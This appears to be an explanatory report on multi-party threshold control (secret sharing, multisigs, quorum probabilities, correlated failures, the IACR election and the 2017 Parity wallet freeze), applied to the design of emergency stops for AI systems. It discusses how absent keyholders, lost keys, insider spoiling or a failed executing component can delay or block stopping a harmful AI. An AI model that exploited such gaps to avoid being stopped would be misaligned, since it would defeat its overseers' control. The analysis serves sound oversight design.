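# Lost keys and unreachable keyholders: how multi-party control fails when action is urgent

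## How multi-party control works and how it can block action

Multi-party control requires several people to approve an action before it goes ahead. It is meant to keep any one person from misusing a power that belongs to a group. It can also keep the group from using that power at all, which matters most when the action is urgent.

Suppose five people each hold a key for signing an order to shut down a computer system, and the order takes effect once any three have signed. At three in the morning the system starts doing damage, and the engineer on duty calls all five. Two answer and sign within minutes. The third is on a flight, and the fourth has silenced her phone. The fifth changed laptops in the spring and no longer has his key, though he has not noticed. The order has two valid signatures but needs three, so the system keeps running.

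Each of the five is a keyholder, a person or organisation whose key, password or formal approval the action needs. Under a k-of-n threshold, any k of the n keyholders must approve, and the threshold here is 3-of-5. A quorum is a set of keyholders large enough to meet the threshold. The time to quorum runs from the first call for approval until the k-th approval arrives. In this example, it lasts until the fourth keyholder wakes or the third one lands.

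### Signatures, multisigs and split keys

A digital signature is a number that a computer calculates from a message and a secret number, the private key. A matching public key lets anyone check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since. Computing the private key from the public key is infeasible. A machine that stores the five public keys can therefore verify a stop order even if it arrives over an untrusted network. The check is pure arithmetic, so an owner who has lost her private key cannot produce a valid signature, even if she can prove her identity beyond doubt.

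The simplest way to require several approvals is a multisig, an account or program that acts only after it receives k of n separate digital signatures. *Threshold ECDSA with an Offline Recovery Party* (2020) explains that multisig cryptocurrency wallets use ordinary signatures and release funds only when enough of them match a prescribed list of public keys.

The alternative is to split a single key into parts. With physical locks, this quickly becomes impractical. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. Each of the 462 possible groups of five must be kept out by a different lock, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

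Shamir's scheme replaces the locks with points on a curve. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. The person splitting the key picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is the key and gives each keyholder one other point on it. Any k keyholders can combine their points to recover the curve and the key, but k − 1 points reveal nothing about the key.

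Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019), in *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The secret is 6, five friends are to share it, and any three should be able to recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The polynomial is

$$p(x) = 6 + 9x + 8x^2 \pmod{11}$$

and the friends numbered 1 to 5 receive the values 1, 1, 6, 5 and 9. For the first three friends, the recovery formula works out as

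$$p(0) = 3p(1) - 3p(2) + p(3) = 3 - 3 + 6 = 6.$$

Without the third friend, the first two can get as far as 3 − 3 but lack the next number. It could be anything from 0 to 10, so all eleven possible secrets remain equally likely. Their two key shares (a key share is one part of a split key) give them no information about the secret.

When a split key is put back together, one computer briefly holds all of it. Brandão and colleagues describe how threshold cryptography avoids this. Each party computes part of the signature from its own share, and the parts combine into a valid signature without the whole key ever existing in one place. With either a multisig or a split key, k keyholders still have to act, so a duty engineer at three in the morning can't proceed alone.

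### Why groups accept such rules

Shamir gives the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally. If every executive has a copy of the signing key, the system is convenient but easy to misuse, while requiring all of them to cooperate on every cheque is safe but inconvenient. The usual compromise is to require three signatures, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices to forge a cheque. Brandão and colleagues similarly point to the risk that a bank employee who approves high-value transfers goes rogue.

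Multi-party control also protects against theft and coercion. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, someone who steals one key or threatens one keyholder still needs two more keys to act. The second and third signers may also catch a mistaken order before it takes effect.

These reasons apply to stop orders as well as to money. A false stop, which is an emergency stop ordered by mistake or with bad intent, can do serious harm if many people depend on the system. If one person can halt the system alone, so can anyone who steals that person's key.

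### Safety and liveness

A threshold is supposed to provide what computer scientists call safety and liveness. A safety property stipulates that some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property stipulates that some "good thing" eventually does. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction for computer programs in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave a precise definition of liveness. Under multi-party control, safety means that a forbidden or unauthorised action never happens, and liveness means that an authorised action eventually does.

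The formal definition of liveness is surprisingly lenient. Alpern and Schneider require only that, whatever has happened so far, the good thing can still happen later. A stop order that has waited a year for its third signature has not violated liveness in this sense, because the signature might arrive tomorrow. For an emergency stop the definition needs a clock: the authorised action must happen, and happen in time. (Strictly, a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, since nothing that happens afterwards can repair a missed one. The practical sense of the word is more useful here.)

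Raising k improves safety but harms liveness. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) states that a k-of-n rule for signing keys tolerates the loss of up to n − k keys and the leak of up to k − 1. For three keyholders, the limits are as follows.

| Rule | Keys that can be missing while the group can still act | Keys a thief can hold without being able to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1-of-3 | 2 | 0 |
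| 2-of-3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3-of-3 | 0 | 2 |

Each row adds up to two, and in general the sum is n − 1. With a fixed number of keyholders, protecting against one more thief means tolerating one fewer absence. Adding keyholders is the only way to raise both counts, and Shamir recommends n = 2k − 1, which divides the tolerance equally. The 3-of-5 rule fits that pattern and can tolerate two missing keyholders, but three were missing on the night of the emergency.

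These counts don't measure how likely each event is, though. NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report from the US standards institute, warns against assuming that a higher threshold directly means higher security. More shares also mean more places to attack, and a scheme that keeps a key secret can do poorly at keeping it available.

In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers, could not decrypt the result of its annual election, an example of the bottom row of the table. The online voting system, Helios, split the key material among three trustees, all of whom had to take part in decryption, and one had permanently lost his private key. According to the association's statement, reproduced in Gutmann's *When your security is too secure* (2025), the rule was meant to stop any two trustees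 from colluding to fix the outcome or read individual votes. heise online's *WTF* concluded that the cryptographers had seemingly considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The association voided the election and began a new one with a 2-of-3 rule, as Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports. The new rule allows decryption after one key is lost, but it also allows two trustees to collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent.

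Groups can try to avoid the trade-off by giving a helper, such as a friend or a company, the power to restore access. *SoK* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026) compared 77 published key-recovery systems and found that measures to improve liveness tend to create new opportunities for abuse. A thief can bribe, deceive or threaten the helper, for instance.

### Three ways an action gets blocked

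A multi-party action can be blocked for three different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. People often describe all three as lost keys.

The key may be permanently lost, in which case waiting does not help. In cryptocurrency, no central authority can restore control of a wallet once its private key is gone, so the group needs either enough other keys or a recovery method it set up beforehand. A loss can also go unnoticed, like the one on the old laptop, until someone requests a signature.

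In other cases the key works but the keyholder can't be reached before the deadline. Security Magazine quotes Apostol Vassilev of NIST saying that people "get sick or go on vacation". These absences end, but an emergency doesn't leave time to wait. In some arrangements, a party is absent by design. *Threshold ECDSA with an Offline Recovery Party* concerns wallets with a third party that helps only if a key goes missing, and notes that such a party is usually unwilling to bear the cost of frequent online cooperation. This is sensible for recovering savings over a week, but a quorum that has to form in ten minutes shouldn't depend on that party.

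The last cause is a fault in the system that should carry out the order, which can block action even when every keyholder is present with a working key. In the Parity wallet freeze of 2017, for example, the owners kept their keys, but the program that their wallets relied on had stopped working. More signatures, spare keys or a better telephone list would not help in such a case.

Published terms only partly separate these causes. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues distinguish loss from unavailability, but they use "unavailability" both for a person who cannot take part and for a network or blockchain that cannot. Separating the two is useful for an emergency stop, because an unavailable person is a reason to have more people on duty, while an unavailable network or blockchain is a reason to have a second way of halting the machine.

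A keyholder may also be present and refuse to sign. Shamir observed that a veto held by every member can "paralyze the activities of the group", and that a suitable threshold k gives a large enough minority the power to block. The rule is meant to allow refusals, but an engineer waiting for a signature can hardly tell a keyholder who is still deciding from one who is asleep.

A single cause can also make several keys or keyholders unavailable at once, which engineers call a correlated failure. Five keyholders who depend on one mobile network, or who are all at the same conference, offer much less protection than five independent ones. The emergency itself may be the cause if the failing system also carries the messages used to summon the keyholders.

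### Why a late stop is different from a late payment

If a company cannot gather three signatures on Friday, it can pay its supplier on Monday. The delay causes some irritation and perhaps a late fee, but the money stays where it was. Much of threshold cryptography fits cases like this. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, ask designers to prove that their schemes protect critical properties, such as the secrecy of the key, even when some participants cheat. Where availability is not critical, they accept "security with abort", which means that a cheating participant can still make the procedure fail.

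That concession is reasonable for payments, because an aborted payment leaves everything as it was, but an aborted stop order leaves the dangerous system running. If the system does most of its damage in the first ten minutes, a stop that arrives after forty does little good, even if every signature on it is valid. An insider who wants the damage to continue would only need to spoil the procedure, without forging anything. Some payments are just as urgent, such as a transfer that moves funds out of a thief's reach, so the risk depends on the deadline rather than the type of order.

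The harm from a missing quorum also depends on what the system does when it receives no order. If the system runs until it is told to stop, absent keyholders prolong the harm. If it needs periodic permission to keep running, absent keyholders cause a false stop. Requiring permission limits the delay in stopping a harmful system but does not remove it. If keyholders renew the permission once a day, a system that goes wrong just after a renewal can run for almost 24 hours before it halts by itself. Which default suits an AI system depends largely on how much harm a false stop would do compared with a late one.

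### What kinds of evidence exist

*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) seeks the threshold that minimises an owner's combined expected loss from theft and lockout. It finds that better protection of the keys justifies a higher threshold, the opposite of what one might expect. But the paper assumes the relationship between threshold and risk rather than measuring it, and it treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as the same rule, although 4-of-6 can tolerate one more missing key. It also counts lockout as a loss of all the funds and does not account separately for delayed access. The model is therefore a guide to storing bitcoin but only a loose guide to stopping a machine.

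Single cases such as the IACR election prove that a failure can happen and often show exactly how. They cannot show how common such failures are, because elections in which all the trustees kept their keys do not make the news. Official inquiries into outages and accidents give more detail, sometimes including who telephoned whom and when. But they too follow disasters, and most concern organisations where the missing approval was a person's decision and involved no cryptography.

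Incident datasets come closest to measuring time to quorum. Blockchains are the best source because they publicly record the time of each emergency pause, and the start of the attack is usually on record too. There is usually no record of when someone first called the keyholders, so the interval from attack to pause combines detection delays with signing delays.

The evidence for the technical remedies consists mostly of prototypes. Of the 77 systems that Becerra Sanchez and colleagues reviewed, 56 had a prototype, 28 had a formal proof, and some had both. Three had a user study, and one had evidence from operational deployment. Researchers have often shown that recovery can work on a computer, but hardly ever that people can carry it out in an emergency. Incidents with AI systems bear most directly on the emergency stop of an AI, but they are recent and few, so most conclusions about a missing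 quorum there have to come from the older fields.

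## What probability theory predicts about reaching a quorum

A group that knows how often its keyholders answer in time can calculate how often it will reach a quorum. The basic calculation assumes that keyholders miss requests independently of one another, but those who sleep at the same hours are likely to be unreachable at the same time.

### The chance of a quorum before the deadline

Suppose three keyholders each have a 90% chance, independently, of answering before the deadline, and two must answer to reach a quorum. The probability that all three answer is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The probability that one particular keyholder is missing while the other two answer is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Any of the three could be the missing one, so the probability that exactly two answer is 3 × 0.081 = 0.243. The group therefore reaches a quorum with probability 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

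The same count works for any group. If each of n keyholders answers in time with probability p, the chance that exactly i of them answer is the number of ways to pick i people out of n, times the probability of each such outcome. A k-of-n rule succeeds when i is at least k, so

$$P(\text{quorum}) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

Engineers have long used this formula for machines with spare parts. In the NASA technical note *Tables of Component Reliability for Binomial Redundancy Applications*, Bien (1969) applied it to spacecraft radiators built from several hundred sealed chambers, a minimum number of which had to survive meteoroids. For keyholders, the formula gives the following chances.

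| Rule | p = 0.9 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-of-3 | 0.972 | 0.784 | 0.500 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.729 | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.991 | 0.837 | 0.500 |
| 9-of-12 | 0.974 | 0.493 | 0.073 |

With reliable keyholders, 9-of-12 is about as dependable as 2-of-3. If p, the chance that any one keyholder responds, falls to 0.5, perhaps because the emergency comes on a public holiday, 2-of-3 still reaches a quorum half the time, but 9-of-12 does so only about one time in fourteen. In a large group, the share of members who respond stays close to p, so a rule that needs three quarters of them usually succeeds when p is comfortably above 0.75 and usually fails when p is below it.

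The same effect also means that a bigger group can make do with less dependable members, as long as each member's reliability stays above the threshold fraction. In Bien's tables, to reach 99% reliability when 60% of the parts must work, each part needs a reliability of 0.850 in a 6-of-10 system, 0.740 in a 30-of-50 system and 0.704 in a 60-of-100 system.

When members fail more than half the time, adding members makes a majority rule worse. In *Optimal availability quorum systems*, Amir and Wool (1998) studied computer systems in which any two quorums must share a member. They found that a majority rule is best when all members are equally reliable and each fails less than half the time, but that when every member fails more than half the time, the best system relies on the most reliable one alone. In *Quorum Availability*, Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, found this deeply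 counter-intuitive and passed on a reader's explanation that removing two members from such a group removes, on average, two failures.

Databases need overlapping quorums so that two separate groups can't approve contradictory changes. Stop orders don't need this overlap, because two groups that both order a stop don't contradict each other. A designer can therefore consider 1-of-5 or 2-of-5, which Amir and Wool's result excludes, and accept a higher risk of false stops.

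Real keyholders also differ in reliability. Calculating the chance of a quorum then requires summing over every possible combination of people, and the most dependable rule may give them unequal votes. Amir and Wool use weights proportional to the logarithm of the odds that a member works, so someone who answers 90% of the time gets more than five times the vote of someone who answers 60%. They also warn against treating a machine as infallible because it has no recorded failures, and the same caution applies to a keyholder who answered every drill last year. If a group fears a corrupt insider, such weights may give too much power to the most responsive keyholders.

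### How long a quorum takes

Predicting the time to quorum requires a model of how quickly each keyholder answers. The simplest is the exponential distribution, under which a keyholder who has not yet answered has the same chance of answering in the next minute no matter how long they have been silent.

*Slow and Stale Gradients Can Win the Race* (2020), a paper on training machine-learning models across many computers, sketches the derivation. Suppose each of five keyholders takes T minutes on average. With all five phones ringing, the first answer comes after T/5 on average. Four people remain, and since their earlier silence makes no difference, the next answer takes another T/4. The third takes T/3 more, and so on. For a k-of-n rule, the average time to quorum is

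$$E = T\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-k+1}\right) = T\,(H_n - H_{n-k}),$$

where $H_n = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$ and $H_0 = 0$.

If T is 30 minutes, the average waits for each successive signature in a group of five are 6, 7.5, 10, 15 and 30 minutes. A 1-of-5 rule therefore takes 6 minutes on average, 3-of-5 takes 23.5 and 5-of-5 takes 68.5. The last signature takes longer on average than the first three together. A 9-of-12 rule takes an average of 38 minutes, since the group never has to wait for its three slowest members.

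A 3-of-5 group that takes 23.5 minutes on average to reach a quorum cannot promise a stop within 25. *On the Delay-Storage Trade-off in Content Download from Coded Distributed Storage Systems* (2013) uses the same mathematics for downloading any k of n blocks of data, and its variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 14 minutes for 3-of-5. Within half an hour, each keyholder answers with probability 0.63 and the group reaches its quorum with probability 0.74. To be 95% sure of a quorum, the group has to allow 50 minutes. If an AI system had to stop within fifteen minutes, the third signature would usually come too late.

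The half-hour average is an assumption, which recorded blockchain pauses can help to check. The exponential model also underestimates delays when keyholders are absent. A keyholder who hasn't answered for an hour at three in the morning is probably asleep, and so is less likely to answer in the next minute than at the first call. If any keyholder has lost their key, a 5-of-5 group can never reach a quorum.

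### Keys that disappear between emergencies

Keys can go missing long before anyone needs them. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being lost in any year, and nobody checks or replaces the keys. Each key then survives three years with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.857. Setting p to this value in the quorum formula gives the chance that enough keys still exist.

| Rule | After 3 years | After 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
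| 3-of-3 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

The 5% figure is illustrative. In *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, Eyal (2021) lists user studies of how often keys fail as one of the things the field critically lacks.

After three years, a 3-of-5 group has a 98% chance of still having enough keys for a quorum, but there is a 54% chance that at least one key has been lost. If the same three people usually sign, nobody will notice. Each lost key leaves the group with one fewer spare to cover for absent people. If each key survives with probability 0.857 and its keyholder answers in time with probability 0.9, both happen with probability 0.77, and the chance of a quorum is 0.92. The group's risk of failing to reach a quorum has risen from 0.9% with no keys lost to about 8%, although key loss alone would prevent a quorum only 2% of the time.

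Regular checks remove most of this risk. If the group tests every key once a year and immediately replaces any that are gone, the chance of losing three within one year is about 0.12%. Over three years the chance is roughly 0.35%, compared with 2.3% for a group that never checks. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* describes a design for storing bitcoin that includes replaceable devices and health checks, and it calls for finding each fault before several accumulate.

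### When keyholders fail together

The calculations so far have treated keyholders' absences as independent, but sleep alone is enough to break that assumption. Suppose every keyholder sleeps eight hours a day and always answers when awake, so that each is available two thirds of the time. With p = 2/3, the formula gives a 3-of-5 group a 79% chance of a quorum.

If all five live in one city and sleep at the same time, they can form a quorum for only 16 hours a day, or 67% of the time, and a night-time emergency has to wait until morning. If two keyholders are at one site, two at another and one at a third, with an eight-hour time difference between sites, one site is always asleep and at least three people are always awake, so they can always form a quorum. Each person is awake for 16 hours a day in both cases, so the difference between 67% and 100% comes entirely from when they sleep.

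However, the spread-out group has at most one spare signer. For 16 hours a day, one of the pairs is asleep and all three of the others have to sign. Four people are awake only while the single keyholder sleeps, so a 4-of-5 rule would work for just eight hours a day. If people who are awake answer with probability 0.9 instead of always, the group will sometimes miss its quorum.

| Where a group needing three signatures lives | Keyholders awake | Chance of a quorum |
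| --- | --- | --- |
| Five in one city, 16 hours a day | 5 | 0.991 |
| Five in one city, 8 hours a day | 0 | 0 |
| Sites of 2, 2 and 1, 16 hours a day | 3 | 0.729 |
| Sites of 2, 2 and 1, 8 hours a day | 4 | 0.948 |
| Sites of 2, 2 and 2, all day | 4 | 0.948 |

Spreading five keyholders out removes the hours in which a stop is impossible, but during the city's daytime the spread-out group does worse than the city group. Adding a sixth keyholder removes most of that disadvantage, because requiring three signatures out of six leaves one spare keyholder at every hour. A thief still needs three keys but has six to try instead of five. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least three rises from 0.12% to 0.22%.

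Brooker describes a similar design for computers. Nine machines spread across three data centres still have a majority of five after losing one whole data centre and one more machine. He writes that the formula for independent machines is "mostly useless" once failures are correlated, and that what matters then is the cause of the correlation.

Safety engineers call such events common-cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on them, starting with a reactor safety study in 1975. Punnekkat and co-authors report in a review that the beta-factor model has become the usual way to quantify these failures because the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 covers it. In this model, a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a shared cause that disables all the components at once.

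Suppose each keyholder is unavailable 10% of the time, and a tenth of that is due to a shared cause, such as a telephone outage, that makes everyone unreachable at once. The outage blocks every quorum 1% of the time, whatever the size of the group. If absences were independent, requiring 5 of 9 keyholders instead of 3 of 5 would cut the failure rate from 0.86% to 0.09%. With the shared cause, it only falls from 1.6% to 1.1%. Once the group is moderately large, a second way to reach people helps more than adding another keyholder.

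### Ray and Saraswathi's best threshold

The quorum formula shows how much a given rule reduces availability, but choosing a rule also requires putting a value on losses from theft. Ray and Saraswathi do this for bitcoin worth V. They describe a rule only by its threshold fraction τ = k/n. The owner can gather enough signatures with probability p(τ), and an attacker can do so with probability q(τ).

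If the owner cannot sign, the whole sum counts as lost, whether or not the attacker can take it. If both can sign, they race for the money and the owner loses half the time. Treating the two probabilities as independent gives an expected loss of

$$L(\tau) = \frac{V}{2}\,p(\tau)\,q(\tau) + V\,(1 - p(\tau)).$$

Both probabilities fall as the threshold rises. To get an exact answer, Ray and Saraswathi choose the curves

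$$p(\tau) = 1 - \frac{a}{2}\tau^2, \qquad q(\tau) = 1 - \frac{b}{2}\tau^2,$$

where a measures how quickly a higher threshold locks out the owner and b how quickly it locks out the attacker. Substituting these into the loss and writing x for τ² gives a parabola,

$$\frac{L}{V} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{(b-a)\,x}{4} + \frac{ab\,x^2}{8},$$

whose lowest point is at x = (b − a)/(ab). The best threshold is therefore

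$$\tau^* = \sqrt{\frac{b-a}{ab}}.$$

(The paper's appendix prints an extra 2 in the denominator, but the line just before it leads to the formula above.) Since (b − a)/(ab) equals 1/a − 1/b, τ* increases when b rises or a falls. Better-protected keys therefore justify a higher threshold, because a safe that hinders thieves raises b and a fireproof copy of the key lowers a.

For a = 1 and b = 2.5, the best threshold is 0.775, between 3-of-4 and 4-of-5. These values are illustrative and don't describe a wallet anyone would want. At the best threshold, the owner is locked out 30% of the time, the attacker can sign 25% of the time, and the expected loss is 39% of the funds. Using a 2-of-3 rule instead raises the expected loss by less than one percentage point. The curves can't describe a unanimous rule, because the attacker's probability becomes negative above a threshold of 0.894.

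### Whether the threshold should fall over time

Owners lose keys over the years, which suggests that a wallet should gradually become easier to open. Ray and Saraswathi describe a company whose three top executives hold keys under a 2-of-3 rule. After a year any one of them can sign alone, and after five years the chairman can.

The paper's dynamic model multiplies the owner's chance of having enough signatures by $e^{-\lambda t}$ and the attacker's by $e^{-\gamma t}$, so both decline over time. In this model, the best threshold falls from each stage to the next. With a = 1 and b = 2.5, for example, it drops from 0.775 to 0.632 by the time the attacker's chances have fallen by a fifth.

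This result depends entirely on the attacker. If only the owner's chances fade, the original threshold always remains the best choice in the model, because $e^{-\lambda t}$ shrinks the owner's chance by the same proportion under every rule and so leaves the ranking of the rules unchanged.

Real key loss doesn't work that way. In the earlier example, after three years of loss, 2-of-3 still worked with probability 0.94 and 3-of-3 with probability 0.63. If an attacker has a constant 5% chance of holding each key, 3-of-3 is best at the start under Ray and Saraswathi's loss function, applied to three keys one at a time. After three years, 2-of-3 has the lowest expected loss, at 6% of the funds, compared with 7% for 1-of-3 and 37% for 3-of-3. After ten years, 1-of-3 is best by a wide margin. Their advice to lower the threshold is therefore sound for keys that nobody replaces, and the case for it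 is broader than their model suggests.

The paper's treatment of an attacker who grows stronger is less reliable. It states that the threshold should still fall if the attacker's chances grow more slowly than the owner's chances decline, but under its own formula the threshold should rise whenever the attacker's chances grow at all.

### Equal fractions, independent losses and no deadline

Some of the differences between 2-of-3 and 4-of-6, which Ray and Saraswathi leave to future research, are large. If each keyholder answers with probability 0.9, 4-of-6 reaches a quorum slightly more often than 2-of-3 (0.984 against 0.972), but if that probability is 0.5, it does so much less often (0.34 against 0.50). If a thief has a 10% chance of obtaining each key, a theft succeeds 2.8% of the time under 2-of-3 and 0.13% under 4-of-6. The larger group is also a little slower, averaging 28.5 minutes instead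 of 25 if each person takes an average of 30 minutes.

Treating the owner and attacker as independent is also a convenient assumption, and Ray and Saraswathi acknowledge that the two may be correlated in practice, for instance if the attacker knows something about the owner's habits. Physical theft links them directly, because a burglar who takes a hardware key gains it when the owner loses it.

Eyal avoids this problem by starting from individual keys. Each key is safe, lost, leaked (both the owner and the attacker have it) or stolen (only the attacker has it), and a wallet fails if the owner can't open it or the attacker can. With three keys, 2-of-3 is the best rule in many realistic settings. If each key has a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being leaked, a 2-of-3 wallet fails with probability 1.45%. If each key instead has a 10% chance of being stolen, the probability is 2.8%.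 When theft is the only danger, adding a fourth key doesn't help, but adding a fifth does. Eyal still assumes that faults in different keys are independent, and leaves correlation as a question for later work.

Neither model has a deadline, so a late signature counts as much as a prompt one. *Asynchronous Authentication* (Mouallem and Eyal, 2023) extends the key-by-key approach to larger sets of keys and finds that adding a few easily lost ones, such as a memorised password with no backup, can cut the failure rate by orders of magnitude. But messages in its model may take any length of time to arrive, and the system only has to decide eventually, so the gain may not carry over to an emergency.

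A deadline can change which rule is best. Take five keyholders who each need 30 minutes on average to sign, as before, and a thief with a 5% chance of holding each key. Suppose that real emergencies and attempted false stops are equally likely, and that a late stop does as much harm as a false one. Without a deadline, all five keyholders eventually sign, so 5-of-5 is the best rule. If the stop has to happen within 30 minutes, 5-of-5 is too late 90% of the time and 3-of-5 is too late 26% of the time. The best rule is then 2-of-5, which is too late in 6.5% of emergencies and lets 2.3% of attempted false stops succeed.

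## The Parity wallet freeze of 2017

After a quorum signs, something still has to carry out the order. The calculations so far apply only if that step works. It failed on 6 November 2017, when a stranger deleted a program that hundreds of cryptocurrency wallets needed to make payments, freezing the wallets even though no keys had been lost.

The wallets ran on Ethereum, a blockchain that records payments in its currency, ether, and runs small programs called smart contracts. Parity Technologies, a company started by Ethereum co-founder Gavin Wood, gave away software for the network, including a multisig wallet that was popular with companies.

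### One library behind every wallet

An ordinary Ethereum account has a single key, and the network checks the signature. A multisig wallet needs a contract to hold the list of owners and count their approvals. Publishing a contract costs ether, and Qureshi explains that programmers save money by publishing shared code once, as a library that other contracts can call. Each Parity multisig was therefore a small contract that held one group's ether and owner list and passed almost every call to a single library.

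It did so with an instruction called delegatecall. In an ordinary call, the library's code works on the library's own data. In a delegatecall, the same code works on the data of the wallet that called it. Hundreds of wallets could thus share one set of instructions while each kept its own owners and its own ether. Simplified, the two contracts looked like this:

```
WALLET   (one for each group of owners)
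    holds: ether, owners, k
    when ether arrives:     record the deposit
    when an order arrives:  delegatecall LIBRARY with the order

LIBRARY  (one for all the wallets)
    initWallet(new owners, new k):
        if no owners are set:  owners = new owners, k = new k
    pay(recipient, amount):
        if k owners approve:   send the ether
    kill():
        if k owners approve:   delete this contract
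```

A new wallet ran initWallet once to record its owners, who could later use the kill function to close the wallet permanently. Wallets ran both functions from a library through delegatecall, which made the code act on the wallet. If someone called the library directly, the same code acted on the library itself.

### The July theft and the unclaimed library

Until July 2017 the library did not check whether a wallet already had owners. On 19 July a thief called initWallet on wallets already in use and changed their owners (OpenZeppelin, 2017). The thief took about 153,000 ether from three wallets. Developers then used the same flaw to empty the other vulnerable wallets before the thief could, and returned about 377,000 ether, according to *Ethereum Fund Recovery Protocol (EFRP)*, a proposal that owners of frozen wallets published in November 2025.

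Parity deployed a corrected library the next day. The new check protected every wallet that had recorded its owners. But the library was itself a contract with its own owner list, which was empty because Parity never ran initWallet on it. Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* describes ownership of the library as still "up for grabs" while the wallets were already relying on it.

In August a GitHub contributor called 3esmit recommended initialising the library at deployment. According to Parity's explanation, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Parity Publishes Post Mortem on devops199 Hack that Froze $172 Million*, the company interpreted the advice as a "convenience enhancement", added the change to its code and left deployment for a later regular update.

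HackerNoon's *Parity Wallet Hack 2* notes that the existing wallets had the library's address hard-coded, so a new library would not have protected them. Parity could have fixed the vulnerability with one transaction, by calling initWallet on the July library itself, but nobody made that call for 109 days. The call would still have left whoever held Parity's key able to kill the library.

*Parity Multisig Wallet Bug Locks 513k ETH* (2017) reports that at 14:33 UTC on 6 November, a user known as devops199 called initWallet on the library and became its owner. The same user called kill at 15:25, which is the only one of the two times given in Parity's postmortem. The kill function still required the approval of k owners, but whoever calls initWallet also chooses k. A commenter on devops199's GitHub report, *anyone can kill your contract*, noticed that the required number of signatures had been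 set to 0.

The deletion blocked 587 wallets holding 513,774.16 ether, along with other tokens, according to the postmortem quoted by Sophos. HackerNoon valued the ether at about $154 million. Payment orders now did nothing because they went to an address with no code. The line of code that accepted deposits was in the wallet itself, so a frozen wallet could still receive ether but could never pay it out.

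Sixteen wallets held 92% of the ether, according to the recovery proposal, which counts 598 wallets in total instead of 587. The sixteen belonged to projects that had raised money by selling tokens. The blockchain project Polkadot had 306,276 ether and the investment platform ICONOMI 114,939. Some of the smaller projects lost everything they had raised and collapsed.

### Accident or attack

Twenty-nine minutes after the deletion, devops199 wrote on GitHub, "I accidentally killed it." The user told CoinDesk (2017) that they were new to smart contracts and had been following the logic of the July theft. The Register's *Parity's $280m Ethereum wallet freeze was no accident* (2017) gives a different account, in which devops199 had created a buggy wallet and was trying to delete it. It also reports that Cappasity, a startup with 3,264 ether in a frozen wallet, believed the deletion was a deliberate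 hack. Parity's postmortem did not address motive, and said that devops199 "chose" to initialise the library and then "chose" to kill it.

The two calls were separate transactions sent 52 minutes apart, so devops199 is unlikely to have simply pressed the wrong button. On GitHub, the user also acknowledged not being the contract's owner and having taken it over because it was uninitialised, but that comment came after the damage and may reflect what devops199 had learned by then. Theft also seems unlikely, because the deletion brought the user no ether and the user reported it within half an hour. Most likely, someone experimenting with a known exploit took each step on purpose without understanding that hundreds of wallets depended on the contract, though a vandal could also have left the same record.

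For the design of such systems, the motive matters less than the access. The library had a built-in function to destroy itself, and for more than three months any stranger could have used it. Without that function, devops199 would only have become the owner of an empty wallet. Finance Magnates' *Parity* reports that the company acknowledged the freeze could have been avoided.

### Why no threshold would have helped

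On the evening of 6 November, the owners of a 2-of-3 wallet could still have met, signed a payment with all three keys and sent it to the network. A 1-of-3 wallet was just as stuck, and so was one with twenty keyholders. The chance that an order takes effect is a product of two terms, if the two are independent:

$$P(\text{action}) = P(\text{quorum}) \times P(\text{the component that executes orders works}).$$

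No choice of k and n can make up for a low second term, as with a telephone outage that cuts off every keyholder. In the Parity case, that term fell to zero for every wallet at once, so an owner who had spread their ether over ten of these wallets would have lost the use of all ten. An AI system whose stop orders all passed through one program would have the same weakness.

Parity's ordinary single-key wallets kept working. The frozen wallets depended on an additional component because their owners had chosen multi-party control, which needed a contract to count approvals. A split key avoids that dependency because the network receives only an ordinary signature.

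If every Parity multisig wallet had contained the full code, a stranger could not have disabled them all by deleting one library, but each wallet would have cost more to publish. *Parity Wallet Hack Reloaded*, by the security company OpenZeppelin, argued for a library with no changeable data of its own, which would have removed the vulnerability that devops199 used. It also argued for a mechanism that could switch wallets to a safe replacement library, which would have allowed recovery after the deletion. But whoever controls that mechanism can also replace good code with bad, so it needs its own keyholders and its own threshold.

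A safety failure in the library, which obeyed a stranger, had thus caused a liveness failure in every wallet that relied on it.

### Attempts to change the ledger

After the July theft, rescuers could get into the vulnerable wallets through the same flaw the thief had used, but in November no such flaw was left. The remaining option was to restore the library's code by editing Ethereum's ledger, which no administrator has the power to do. It would require a hard fork, in which all the computers that run the network adopt new software at an agreed moment. Any that did not would continue with a separate ledger.

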